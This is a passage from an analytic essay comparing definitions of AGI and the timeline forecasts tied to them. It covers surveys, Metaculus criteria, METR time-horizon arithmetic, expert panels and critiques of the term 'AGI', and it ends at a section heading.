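The preparation for the two questions also differed. Before forecasting full automation, respondents had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably keep it in mind. Someone who reads "every task" gets no such prompt, and may picture a typical task instead. (The most popular category for the last occupation was computing and mathematics,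 with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Three years later, software is one of the things agents do best.)

Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may have forecast when companies would actually replace their workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, makes this mistake when it states that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which is the opposite of what the question says. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the researchers list the confusion of distinct concepts among the errors they corrected in it.

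These explanations are compatible, and their effects cannot be separated using the surveys because the wording, the instructions and the preceding questions all changed together. In the 2023 survey, the answers also varied with the question format, even when the definition was identical. Respondents who chose years for fixed probabilities put HLMI 17 years away, while those who chose probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. By comparison, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and a year of AI progress, including the release of GPT-4, brought the forecast forward by 13 years.

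So the 69-year gap measures the effect of asking a different question, which is broader than the effect of a different definition. It also does not show which date is closer to what researchers believe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls "every task" a very high bar and stresses that it includes physical as well as intellectual tasks. If respondents had taken that literally, they might have put HLMI much later, so 2047 could be the less reliable figure. People can still make AGI sound close by quoting the HLMI date, or distant by quoting the survey's other date.

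The meaning of the abbreviation HLMI also varies between studies. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which was based on a separate 2019 survey, used it for "human-level machine intelligence" and required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks came from O\*NET, an American database of occupations. The machines only had to manage this collectively, so narrow programs could qualify together, and they did not have to be cheaper than people. Sarma and colleagues give a third meaning, the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In one passage they attach AI Impacts' 2047 date to this definition, although AI Impacts asked about something much harder.

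### Easier targets

Researchers give much earlier dates when the definition requires less. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it was not trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the survey, 22.3% said such a system already existed, 24.3% expected one within two years, and 19.4% expected one in three to five years.

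About two-thirds of the Cybernews respondents expected AGI by the end of 2031, whereas the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042. Part of the difference must come from the change from "every task" to "a wide range" in the definition. But the Cybernews sample was small, and its respondents had seen nearly two more years of progress, so it is impossible to say how large that part is.

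*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the same group's expectations for two targets. Of the Anthropic staff surveyed, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only a little over half expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. The American public's figures were lower, but they also favored the discovery, which 39% of adults expected, while 5% of workers expected AI to be able to do 80% of their work.

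It can be reasonable to expect a Nobel-level discovery before the automation of an ordinary job, because a discovery requires one great success, possibly after thousands of failed attempts, while a job requires adequate work on nearly everything that comes up. A definition based on the best thing a system has done will therefore give an earlier date than one based on how much of a job it can do. Anthropic's staff know AI unusually well and have a financial interest in its success, but both facts apply equally to the two answers.

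### What Metaculus's questions require

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, uses specific tests instead of vague phrases such as "most tasks". Its questions about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system" each have four conditions that a single system must meet.

| Type of test | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test like the one for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges actively try to expose the machine |
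| Understanding | Score 90% on sentences whose pronouns can only be understood with common sense | Score at least 75% in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average |
| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using robotic equipment |

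In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. About 1,800 people had made forecasts on the easier question and about 1,900 on the harder one. The two groups may have included different people, but both came from the same website, so most of the four-year difference probably comes from the two questions' different conditions.

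For the harder question, the model car seems likely to be the last condition met, because it requires a robot with good hands, which progress in software does not guarantee. The exam and the programming problems date from 2020 and 2021, and current agents can probably pass both. It is less clear whether they can pass the long Turing test. GPT-4.5 fooled most judges in five-minute chats, but an expert with two hours has far more time to find a weakness.

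The question on weakly general AI may be held up by its rules rather than by what systems can do. The rules allow fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data, and the data for a model trained on much of the internet almost certainly includes more. Nobody awards the Loebner Prize any longer, so someone would have to organise a similar contest. A system could therefore have all the required abilities for years before the question resolved.

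Neither question rules out a tool-using agent. Each requires a single unified system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it is doing in a game. This excludes four specialised programs packaged together, but it allows a single model that calls tools. The harder question also lets the system be given suitable robotic equipment, so the robot's body counts as something the system uses. It is less clear whether an agent that needed a different, specially built harness for each test would qualify.

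According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They think such forecasts are probably too early compared with surveys, because a forecasting question needs a narrower target than AGI in the broad sense so that someone can settle it, and narrower targets are easier to meet. Most of the conditions are narrower and easier in this way, but a precise question can also contain an incidental requirement, such as the limit on SAT papers, that delays its resolution until long after most people would say the system had passed.

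### Why more conditions mean later dates

Suppose a definition has three conditions, and each has a 50% chance of being met by a certain date. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three are met by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If one breakthrough would satisfy all of them, the chance is 50%. Most real cases probably lie in between. For example, better reasoning helps with both exams and programming, but it helps less with controlling a robot's fingers.

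The same calculation gives dates if we assume that the chance of having met each condition rises by five percentage points a year, from zero at the start of 2026 to 100% at the start of 2046. Each condition alone reaches 50% in 2036, and so do all three together if meeting one means meeting them all. If they are independent, the joint chance reaches 50% only when each condition is 79% likely, which happens late in 2041. With ten independent conditions, it reaches 50% in 2044. A person could give any of these dates without changing her forecast for any single ability.

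One slow condition can delay the forecast date more than several ordinary ones. If the chance of meeting the robot condition rose by only 2.5 percentage points a year, it would not reach 50% until 2046. The other conditions would be certain to be met by then, so the chance of meeting the whole definition would also reach 50% in 2046, however many other conditions it included.

Definitions that use "every" or "all" produce such late forecasts partly because they cannot be met until the slowest of their conditions is met. A definition that covers every occupation has hundreds of conditions, and a cognitive-profile definition that requires full marks on ten abilities has ten. Allowing a few failures makes a definition much easier to meet. If a system has an independent 80% chance of passing each of ten tests, its chance of passing all ten is 11%, but its chance of passing at least eight is 68%.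 Marcus and Brundage's bet requires only eight of its ten tasks, so it is considerably easier to win than a bet on all ten.

### Longer tasks and stricter success rates

Some definitions differ in degree, for example when one requires an agent to complete a month's work and another requires a year's. METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, so it can be used to calculate how far this difference should move the forecast date. The calculation below assumes that the time horizon keeps growing at a constant rate, so it is arithmetic rather than a forecast.

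If an agent's horizon is now 16 hours and doubles every *d* months, it will reach *T* hours in

*d* × log₂(*T*/16) months.

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times 16 hours, or seven doublings away. METR found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates are closer to four months.

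The 16-hour horizon is for a 50% success rate. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 17.4 hours at 50% but 3.1 hours at 80%, so a system at 16 hours might manage about three hours at 80%. Extending METR's formula to 95% gives a horizon of about 27 minutes. If all three horizons double at the same speed, the waiting times in months are as follows.

| Required success rate | Horizon today | Working month, doubling every 4 months | Working month, every 7 months | Working year, every 4 months | Working year, every 7 months |
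|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 13.5 | 24 | 28 | 49 |
| 80% | 3 hours | 23 | 41 | 38 | 66 |
| 95% | 27 minutes | 34 | 60 | 48 | 85 |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% adds about 10 months at the faster pace and 17 at the slower one. Requiring a year's work instead of a month's adds 14 months at the faster pace and 25 at the slower one. The estimates in the 95% row are the least certain.

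These differences are surprisingly small. At the slower pace, even the strictest definition in the table would be met in only about seven years, whereas the two dates in AI Impacts' latest survey are 56 years apart. As long as ability grows exponentially, a definition ten times more demanding takes only 3.3 more doublings to meet. The decades-long gaps in the surveys must therefore come from something this scale leaves out, such as physical work, or from an expectation that growth will slow.

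The scale also leaves out most office work, where horizons may be much shorter than in software. If a system's horizon in some other kind of work is about ten minutes, a hundred times shorter than in software, that work lags behind software by 6.6 doublings. If the two horizons grow equally quickly, including that work in a definition makes the forecast date 27 months later at the faster pace and 47 months later at the slower one.

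Not everyone who knows the trend extends it this way. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert on its panel gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Yet the best horizon at that success rate was already 1.5 hours in April 2026, and either doubling time would bring it to eight hours in 2027.

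### Demonstration, cost and adoption

Sarma and colleagues found forecasters using at least eight targets. Four of them concern how well a system performs:

- Doing most economically valuable work at or above the human level, which is close to the Charter's definition.
- HLMI, in one of its several meanings.
- Matching or exceeding the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Matching a well-educated adult across the main mental abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues require.

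The other four concern what a system does with its abilities, or what follows from them:

- Forming and pursuing complex goals without being told how.
- Automating nearly all AI research, which could speed up further progress.
- Doing original science, from forming a hypothesis to running the experiment.
- Changing society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which forecasters often call "transformative AI".

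Only the last of these depends directly on what happens outside the laboratory. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between the dates when a capability first exists, when people build it into widely used products, and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

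An AI system can demonstrate an ability well before it is worth using. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $340 a game, or 19 times what a human tester cost for each game solved. If the computing cost of the same performance halved every year, it would take a little over four years to match the human cost. A definition that counts the first demonstration would therefore be met about four years earlier than one that requires machines to be cheaper than people, as both of AI Impacts' definitions do. The halving time is invented, and real costs may fall faster or slower.

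A capability can also be "feasible" before anyone has demonstrated it. When AI Impacts asked about specific tasks such as folding laundry, it counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to.

Adoption usually takes longer still. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. They doubt that AI will be as slow, because companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. However, asking a chatbot for a recipe is a much smaller change than handing over a job to it, so the number of users is weak evidence of how soon employers will reorganise their work.

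In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts ability and adoption separately. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within three years of AGI, and a 50% chance that it will within ten. He reasons that the personal computer took about 20 years to spread after it became invaluable for most jobs, and that AI has so far spread faster.

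Adding ten years to 2034 gives 2044 for adoption. This is only a rough estimate, because the medians of two uncertain periods do not simply add up. Both of his estimates allow for very long delays, so the true median would probably be somewhat later. Even so, the same person can reasonably say that AI will take over office work in 2034 or in the mid-2040s without changing any beliefs, depending on whether the question is about ability or use.

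The relevant date depends on the decision. In exercises held in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the timing of security measures should be based on when a capability first appears, because a dangerous system can do harm before it is widely available. Labour and education policies can be based on its later effects on the economy, which are easier to observe.

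## Do forecasters still disagree when they share a definition?

People who agree on what AGI means can still differ by many years about when it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues find that definitions explain only part of the disagreement about timelines. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

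In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a demanding version of AGI. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in predicting world events. The hypothetical AI system would be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It would outperform a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

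Panelists first estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. They then forecast the year, assuming this would happen. The median chance was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

People who quote these years often leave out the condition. Someone who gave the experts' median answers would see an 80% chance that the condition holds and, if it does, a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. That makes the overall chance by 2050 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The experts' 75% date was 2065, which makes the overall chance 60% by then, so it passes 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

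Panelists must also predict what other people will say. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks most colleagues won't admit it until 2045, should answer 2045. A reader commenting on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a critique of an earlier question to the same panel, notes that researchers often ask people to predict others' answers in order to get more honest ones.

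In some ways this definition is easier to meet than HLMI, the standard in the AI Impacts surveys, which includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet researchers in the latest of those surveys gave HLMI an even chance by 2042, well before the panel's date. Requiring that the system be on sale and that most panelists accept it may add a few years, but the two groups probably still expect different things of the technology.

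The experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, again assuming that it comes before 2100. The 26 years between that date and 2065 reflect a typical expert's uncertainty rather than disagreement among experts. The panel's forecasts about programming are better evidence of how much people disagree. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from late 2025 of the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The median expert expected 33%, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. Careless answers are unlikely to explain the difference, since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

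### Kokotajlo, Lifland and the automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts a narrower milestone called the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

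Both forecasts relied on METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo assumed the horizon was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland every 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder needs at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The best 80% horizon at the time was 1.5 hours. Reaching a one-year horizon, counted as 2,000 working hours, would take 10.4 doublings. It would be reached in autumn 2029 at Kokotajlo's pace and early 2030 at Lifland's, so the difference in pace explains only about five months of the two years between their medians. Kokotajlo's median is also more than a year earlier than steady doubling would give, so he must expect the doublings to speed up.

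In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that people disagree strongly about this acceleration, and that it can change the forecast enormously. They added a method that is less sensitive to it. It starts from how much AI already speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If *u* is the speed-up today, *U* is the speed-up that an automated coder would provide, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

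*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo estimates a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These estimates put the automated coder 21 months away, in May 2028. The table changes only the first estimate.

| Speed-up today | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
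| 1.2 | High end of the same study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey of its staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |

The dates span more than two and a half years, although the only input that differs is the estimate of the present. METR thinks its own figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

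Lifland's forecasts are later than Kokotajlo's partly because he trusts the model less. He adds time for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He also adjusted an earlier model's date for a similar milestone, from December 2028 to a median of 2030, which he now thinks was closer than the model's date. Kokotajlo mostly accepts the current model's date, but moves it one month earlier because events have kept close to the pace of *AI 2027*.

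The August forecasts were slightly earlier than April's. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating time horizons, programming speed-ups and company revenue gave nearly the same date, but he chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit they may have favoured ones that fitted their existing views.

The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a standard at least as high as the panel's. Brendan Halstead puts the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, and thinks this stronger AI is quite unlikely to take more than five years after the automated coder. Together, these estimates suggest roughly an even chance of the stronger AI by 2035, about 15 years before the expert panel's median. Part of the gap arises because the project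 has assumed in its forecasts since August that progress is as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down, whereas the panel had to allow for delays of every kind.

### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years and later led AI at Tesla, judges an agent as he would a new employee. In October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel to consider when he would rather give his employees' work to an agent. Karpathy used Claude and Codex every day and found them impressive, but he said that agents could not yet replace an employee or even an intern, because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, were poor at operating a computer, and didn't remember what people told them.

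He expected fixing all this to take about ten years. That estimate was an intuition based on some 15 years of watching predictions about AI succeed or fail. He thought the problems were difficult but solvable, and said that when he averaged it out, "it just feels like a decade to me".

His work at OpenAI on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages made him wary of announcements that agents were ready. The agent almost never found a correct sequence of actions by chance, so it received too little reward to learn from. Researchers first needed language models, which could already interpret much of what is on a screen. He suspected that today's agents might be missing other parts too. Fortune (2025) reports that he considered his timeline five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions.

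In spring 2026, Greg Brockman forecast that AI able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer was only a couple of years away. His standard is similar to Patel's, since such an AI could do most of the work Patel's employees do. Both men have worked at OpenAI and have similar ideas of what AGI would be useful for, but their forecasts are about seven years apart.

Karpathy has since changed his mind about agents. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that in November he wrote about 80% of his code by hand, and in December agents wrote 80% of it. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026) reports that by February he said agents had barely worked before December and now did, though he still thought they needed a person's direction, judgement and taste.

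In October 2026 he went further, saying that in some highly technical fields AI can now do in weeks what used to take leading experts years, though most professionals still saw "only a modest uplift" (Business Today, *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*). His estimate of a decade may be out of date, but his reversal on coding agents does not by itself show by how much, because none of these statements included a new date for AGI and one of the weaknesses he named in 2025, the lack of continual learning, remains.

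### Will the measured trends continue?

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, lists four questions that he thinks divide people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from those who think it is 15 to 25 years away:

- How many human skills does AI need before it can keep improving itself without people?
- Do current models lack essential abilities that today's training methods can't easily supply?
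- Does training on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding, also improve AI at other work?
- If AI takes over AI research, will a shortage of computing power limit the gain?

He also thinks the growth behind recent progress may slow around 2030. Until then, the trend favours the optimists. People have repeatedly predicted that progress was about to stall, and they have been wrong. According to Wiblin, Epoch AI's index of about 40 benchmarks has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as before, though other analyses of the data show less acceleration.

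New evidence has also weakened one reason to expect a slowdown. In January Wiblin thought that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from models using more computation on each question, which would eventually make them more expensive than people. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, then analysed METR's tasks and found that AI's cost had stayed at about 3% of a human's, even as the tasks grew longer. Wiblin now doubts that this cost will slow AI progress much in the next few years.

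The supply of chips is a better reason to expect a slowdown. The world's AI computing power has been tripling every year, partly because AI companies buy chips and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones and games consoles. By 2030 they will be using a large share of all the chips and memory that factories make, and the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. Better chips can make up some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

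The chance of AGI may therefore be high for the next few years and then fall. Wiblin thinks fully automated AI research is plausible in 2028, but also sees a real chance that it will take until the mid-2030s. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Wiblin interviewed for *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), thinks transformative AI is probably about a decade away. He argues for "broad timelines", which give serious weight to both early and late dates.

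### Messy work and learning on the job

The panel's AGI must excel in every office occupation, whereas an automated coder could arrive even if AI remained bad at everything except software. The evidence is least clear about work with vague goals and slow feedback, such as managing staff.

Wiblin reports that on GDPval, a set of professional tasks with clear instructions, AI graders now prefer the human professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though human graders might be harsher. In AA-Briefcase, models have to do a month's work using thousands of disorganised files, and Fable completed everything required in only about 3% of the tasks. In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models finish with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, but the designers think a good human player would make over $60,000. A real shop and a real café with AI managers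 were losing money in July.

Optimists can point to the tenfold rise, while pessimists can point to how much improvement is still needed. Wiblin thinks agents are clearly getting better at messy tasks, but he knows of no test that shows whether they are improving faster or slower at these than at clean tasks. There is no common scale for comparing vending-machine profits with the length of a coding task. No AI company has published how much training its models on checkable tasks helps them with other tasks, though the companies may know from their own experiments.

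Continual learning, or learning on the job, may need a new method, but Opus 4.5 made coding agents useful to tens of thousands of programmers without visible progress in that area. Wiblin's best explanation is that larger-scale training made each step more reliable, until delegating a well-specified task took programmers less time than doing it themselves.

For jobs that depend on experience, the way models store information may still be an obstacle. In his interview with Karpathy, Patel estimated that one version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits per token in its weights during training and 320 kilobytes per token in its context window, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the context window to what a person has in mind right now. Retraining a model every night on the day's work might therefore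 leave it with only a vague memory of a client's habits. The figures measure storage, so the difference in useful knowledge could be much smaller. Wiblin also says that models are still much weaker than people at learning from few examples.

### Can AI research feed on itself?

The shortest timelines assume that AI will speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds it up further. Anthropic has published the most evidence for the first step. According to Wiblin, Anthropic reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's new code, and that each employee produces eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Claude's success rate on hard, open-ended programming tasks rose from 10% to about 75% in nine months.

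Writing code is only part of research, though. Removing a share *f* of the work makes the whole job 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Writing all code instantly would therefore double the speed of research only if programming took up half of the researchers' time. Wiblin doubts that it necessarily would.

Choosing what to study is harder to automate. Claude Mythos would have suggested a better direction for 64% of the decisions that Anthropic's researchers later considered mistakes, but for only 20% of those they thought they had made well. AI models judged which direction was better. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this kind of judgement. However, P-Zero's tests had answers that a computer could check, so they may not represent the hardest choices.

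Computing power may also limit the gain. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and a company that replaced its staff with thousands of AI researchers would have no more chips than before. Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without progress speeding up radically. A researcher told Wiblin that a year of his PhD work from a decade ago would now take an afternoon, thanks largely to shared software. Yet the field's rate of progress had stayed roughly constant, presumably because the remaining problems were harder.

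The best reply is that AI researchers could find ways to get more out of the same chips, which might never happen even if labs hired more ordinary researchers. Wiblin thinks replacing the whole staff could double the rate of progress or multiply it by 20, and that nobody knows which.

The release of Mythos was an early chance to see such a feedback loop. Anthropic's own index recorded six months' progress in three months. Over the next two months, progress returned to its old rate, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. The jump probably came from training a much larger model. Two months is too short to rule out a feedback loop, but the return to the old rate is some evidence against a strong one so far.

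### How earlier forecasts fared

The median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on the hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI's performance on earlier tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

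A reader cautioned that the score came from only 15 problems. Before the survey, the four leading models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which no model had solved before.

The same thing happened on other measures. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR added a model with a 3.1-hour horizon to its chart before the survey closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many such forecasts with the results. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

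Todd was more optimistic than most panelists but still underestimated AI progress. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. In December 2024, the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. OpenAI proposed a solution to one such problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, but mathematicians have not yet confirmed it.

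Optimists did worse when they predicted what AI would do outside tests. The misses listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. The ledger had settled only five forecasts by August and focuses on the most prominent ones, so its tally is weak evidence about optimists in general. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

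Most forecasters expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did, but were roughly right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth by now. This record is a good reason to expect AI to keep beating benchmarks sooner than the median expert predicts. It is a weaker reason to move AGI forecasts earlier by the same amount, because the panel's definition covers the messy work that benchmarks mostly leave out.

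### What would change their minds

Kokotajlo's forecast is the easiest to check soon. If AI doubled programmers' speed in August 2026 and his other estimates are right, it should make them three times as fast by January 2027 and five times as fast by June. A careful trial in mid-2027 that still found only a doubling would be strong evidence that his date is too early. Lifland and the panel's experts should move their dates earlier if the trial found a fivefold gain.

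Wiblin would expect AGI sooner if the AI-run shops began to make a profit and compete successfully with human competitors, because he would take this as a sign that AI could do whole jobs. He would also be impressed if a model suddenly found a new approach to a mathematical problem, since companies don't train models directly to do this. The successful proofs he knows of so far came from methodically applying familiar techniques.

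Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Such results would matter most to people who, like Karpathy in 2025, doubted that agents could do an employee's work.

Other results would favour later dates. Agents might keep improving at coding for another two years while scores on tests like AA-Briefcase barely moved, which would suggest that the training does not carry over. Or a company might automate the work of nearly all its research staff and see its models improve no faster than before. In either case, an automated coder could arrive in 2028, as Kokotajlo expects, while the panel's AGI could still be decades away.

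## Would other terms or milestones serve better?

If an automated coder could arrive decades before AGI as the expert panel defined it, "automated coder" is a more definite term to use than "AGI". Some researchers would therefore stop using "AGI" altogether.

Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, compares the term "AGI" to a cloud. From a distance a cloud looks like one object, and pointing at it gives a rough direction. In the early 2000s, when an AI program might recognise postcodes or filter spam, "AGI" pointed towards far more capable and flexible machines, and the differences between definitions hardly mattered. Today's systems are inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. One speaker may use "AGI" to mean OpenAI's o3 with tools, and another to mean an AI that could run civilisation without people.

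Toner finds that people mainly use "AGI" for two purposes. Some want to predict a sudden change, and she advises them to name the milestone that would cause it. For example, fully automated AI research could lead to runaway progress, and AI as adaptable as people could eliminate jobs for good. Self-sufficient AI would no longer need people to supply its chips and energy, and conscious AI would change how people ought to treat it. Others only want to say that AI still has a long way to go. They can say that, or use "superintelligence", which is also vague but still far enough away to indicate a direction.

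Her four milestones are not equally clear. Adaptability, like the skill-acquisition definition, leaves open how to count earlier training, and consciousness has no accepted test. But even with these two, a listener still knows which consequence the speaker has in mind. Automated AI research is also specific enough to model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses deliberately conservative assumptions, and its median date for automating more than 99% of this research is late 2032.

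### A milestone without sudden effects

In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable goal, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and reaching it changed the world at once. They expect AGI to have neither a clear threshold nor immediate effects. They think AI's economic effects will take decades to arrive, as electricity's did, because companies and laws have to change first. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and it was remarkable because it lasted so long.

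They also argue that nobody can tell whether a new system is AGI until long after its release. If the definition depends on a system's effects, the effects take too long to appear. If it depends on human-like understanding, researchers can't observe that directly. If it depends on test scores, developers will train for the tests. In their example, an AI can't outperform a medical researcher, however capable it is, because people won't allow it to run large experiments on patients by itself.

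That example proves less than they suggest, because a human researcher would need permission for such experiments too, and a fair test would give both the same permissions. The argument about slow effects is stronger, but it depends on whether agents can take over existing jobs without much reorganisation. An agent that reads the same email and uses the same programs as the employee it replaces would require less reorganisation than factories needed to switch to electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical of such "drop-in replacements", and the small effect of AI on employment so far supports their view.

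They allow for one exception, which is that some effects might come suddenly if AI could improve itself without limit, and they want early-warning systems for this. Definitions of AGI don't provide such a warning, because a system could qualify as AGI without being able to improve itself, or the reverse. The shortest timelines also depend on AI speeding up AI research, which is another good reason to track that ability separately, as Toner recommends.

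### AGI as a goal for research

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that sharing the term "AGI" makes researchers think they agree about what they are trying to build. They also argue that a vague goal leads to poor experiments, because researchers can decide afterwards what a result showed. They list eight things that "generality" can mean in machine learning, including the number of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it accepts and its performance on data it did not see in training.

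"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" calls one result of pursuing AGI "generality debt". A team that expects its system to be good at everything can put off deciding what the system is for and how to test it, but someone has to do that work later, when it is harder. The paper also argues that money and fashion have too much influence on the choice of goal. The largest companies can afford the most computing power, while experts in other fields and the people whom AI will affect have little say. Even the ARC puzzles, which their designer meant as a corrective, may become another score that companies compete to raise.

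Blili-Hamelin's team recommends that a wider range of people choose many specific goals in place of one general goal. They admit they can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems, but they expect the hype around the word to persist under any definition. If the field must have a single goal, they would make it "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is vaguer than any definition of AGI discussed so far, though they point out that there are well-established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs.

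Their argument counts against aiming at AGI more than against forecasting it. Meteorologists need a definition of a hurricane even though nobody wants one.

### Is human intelligence general?

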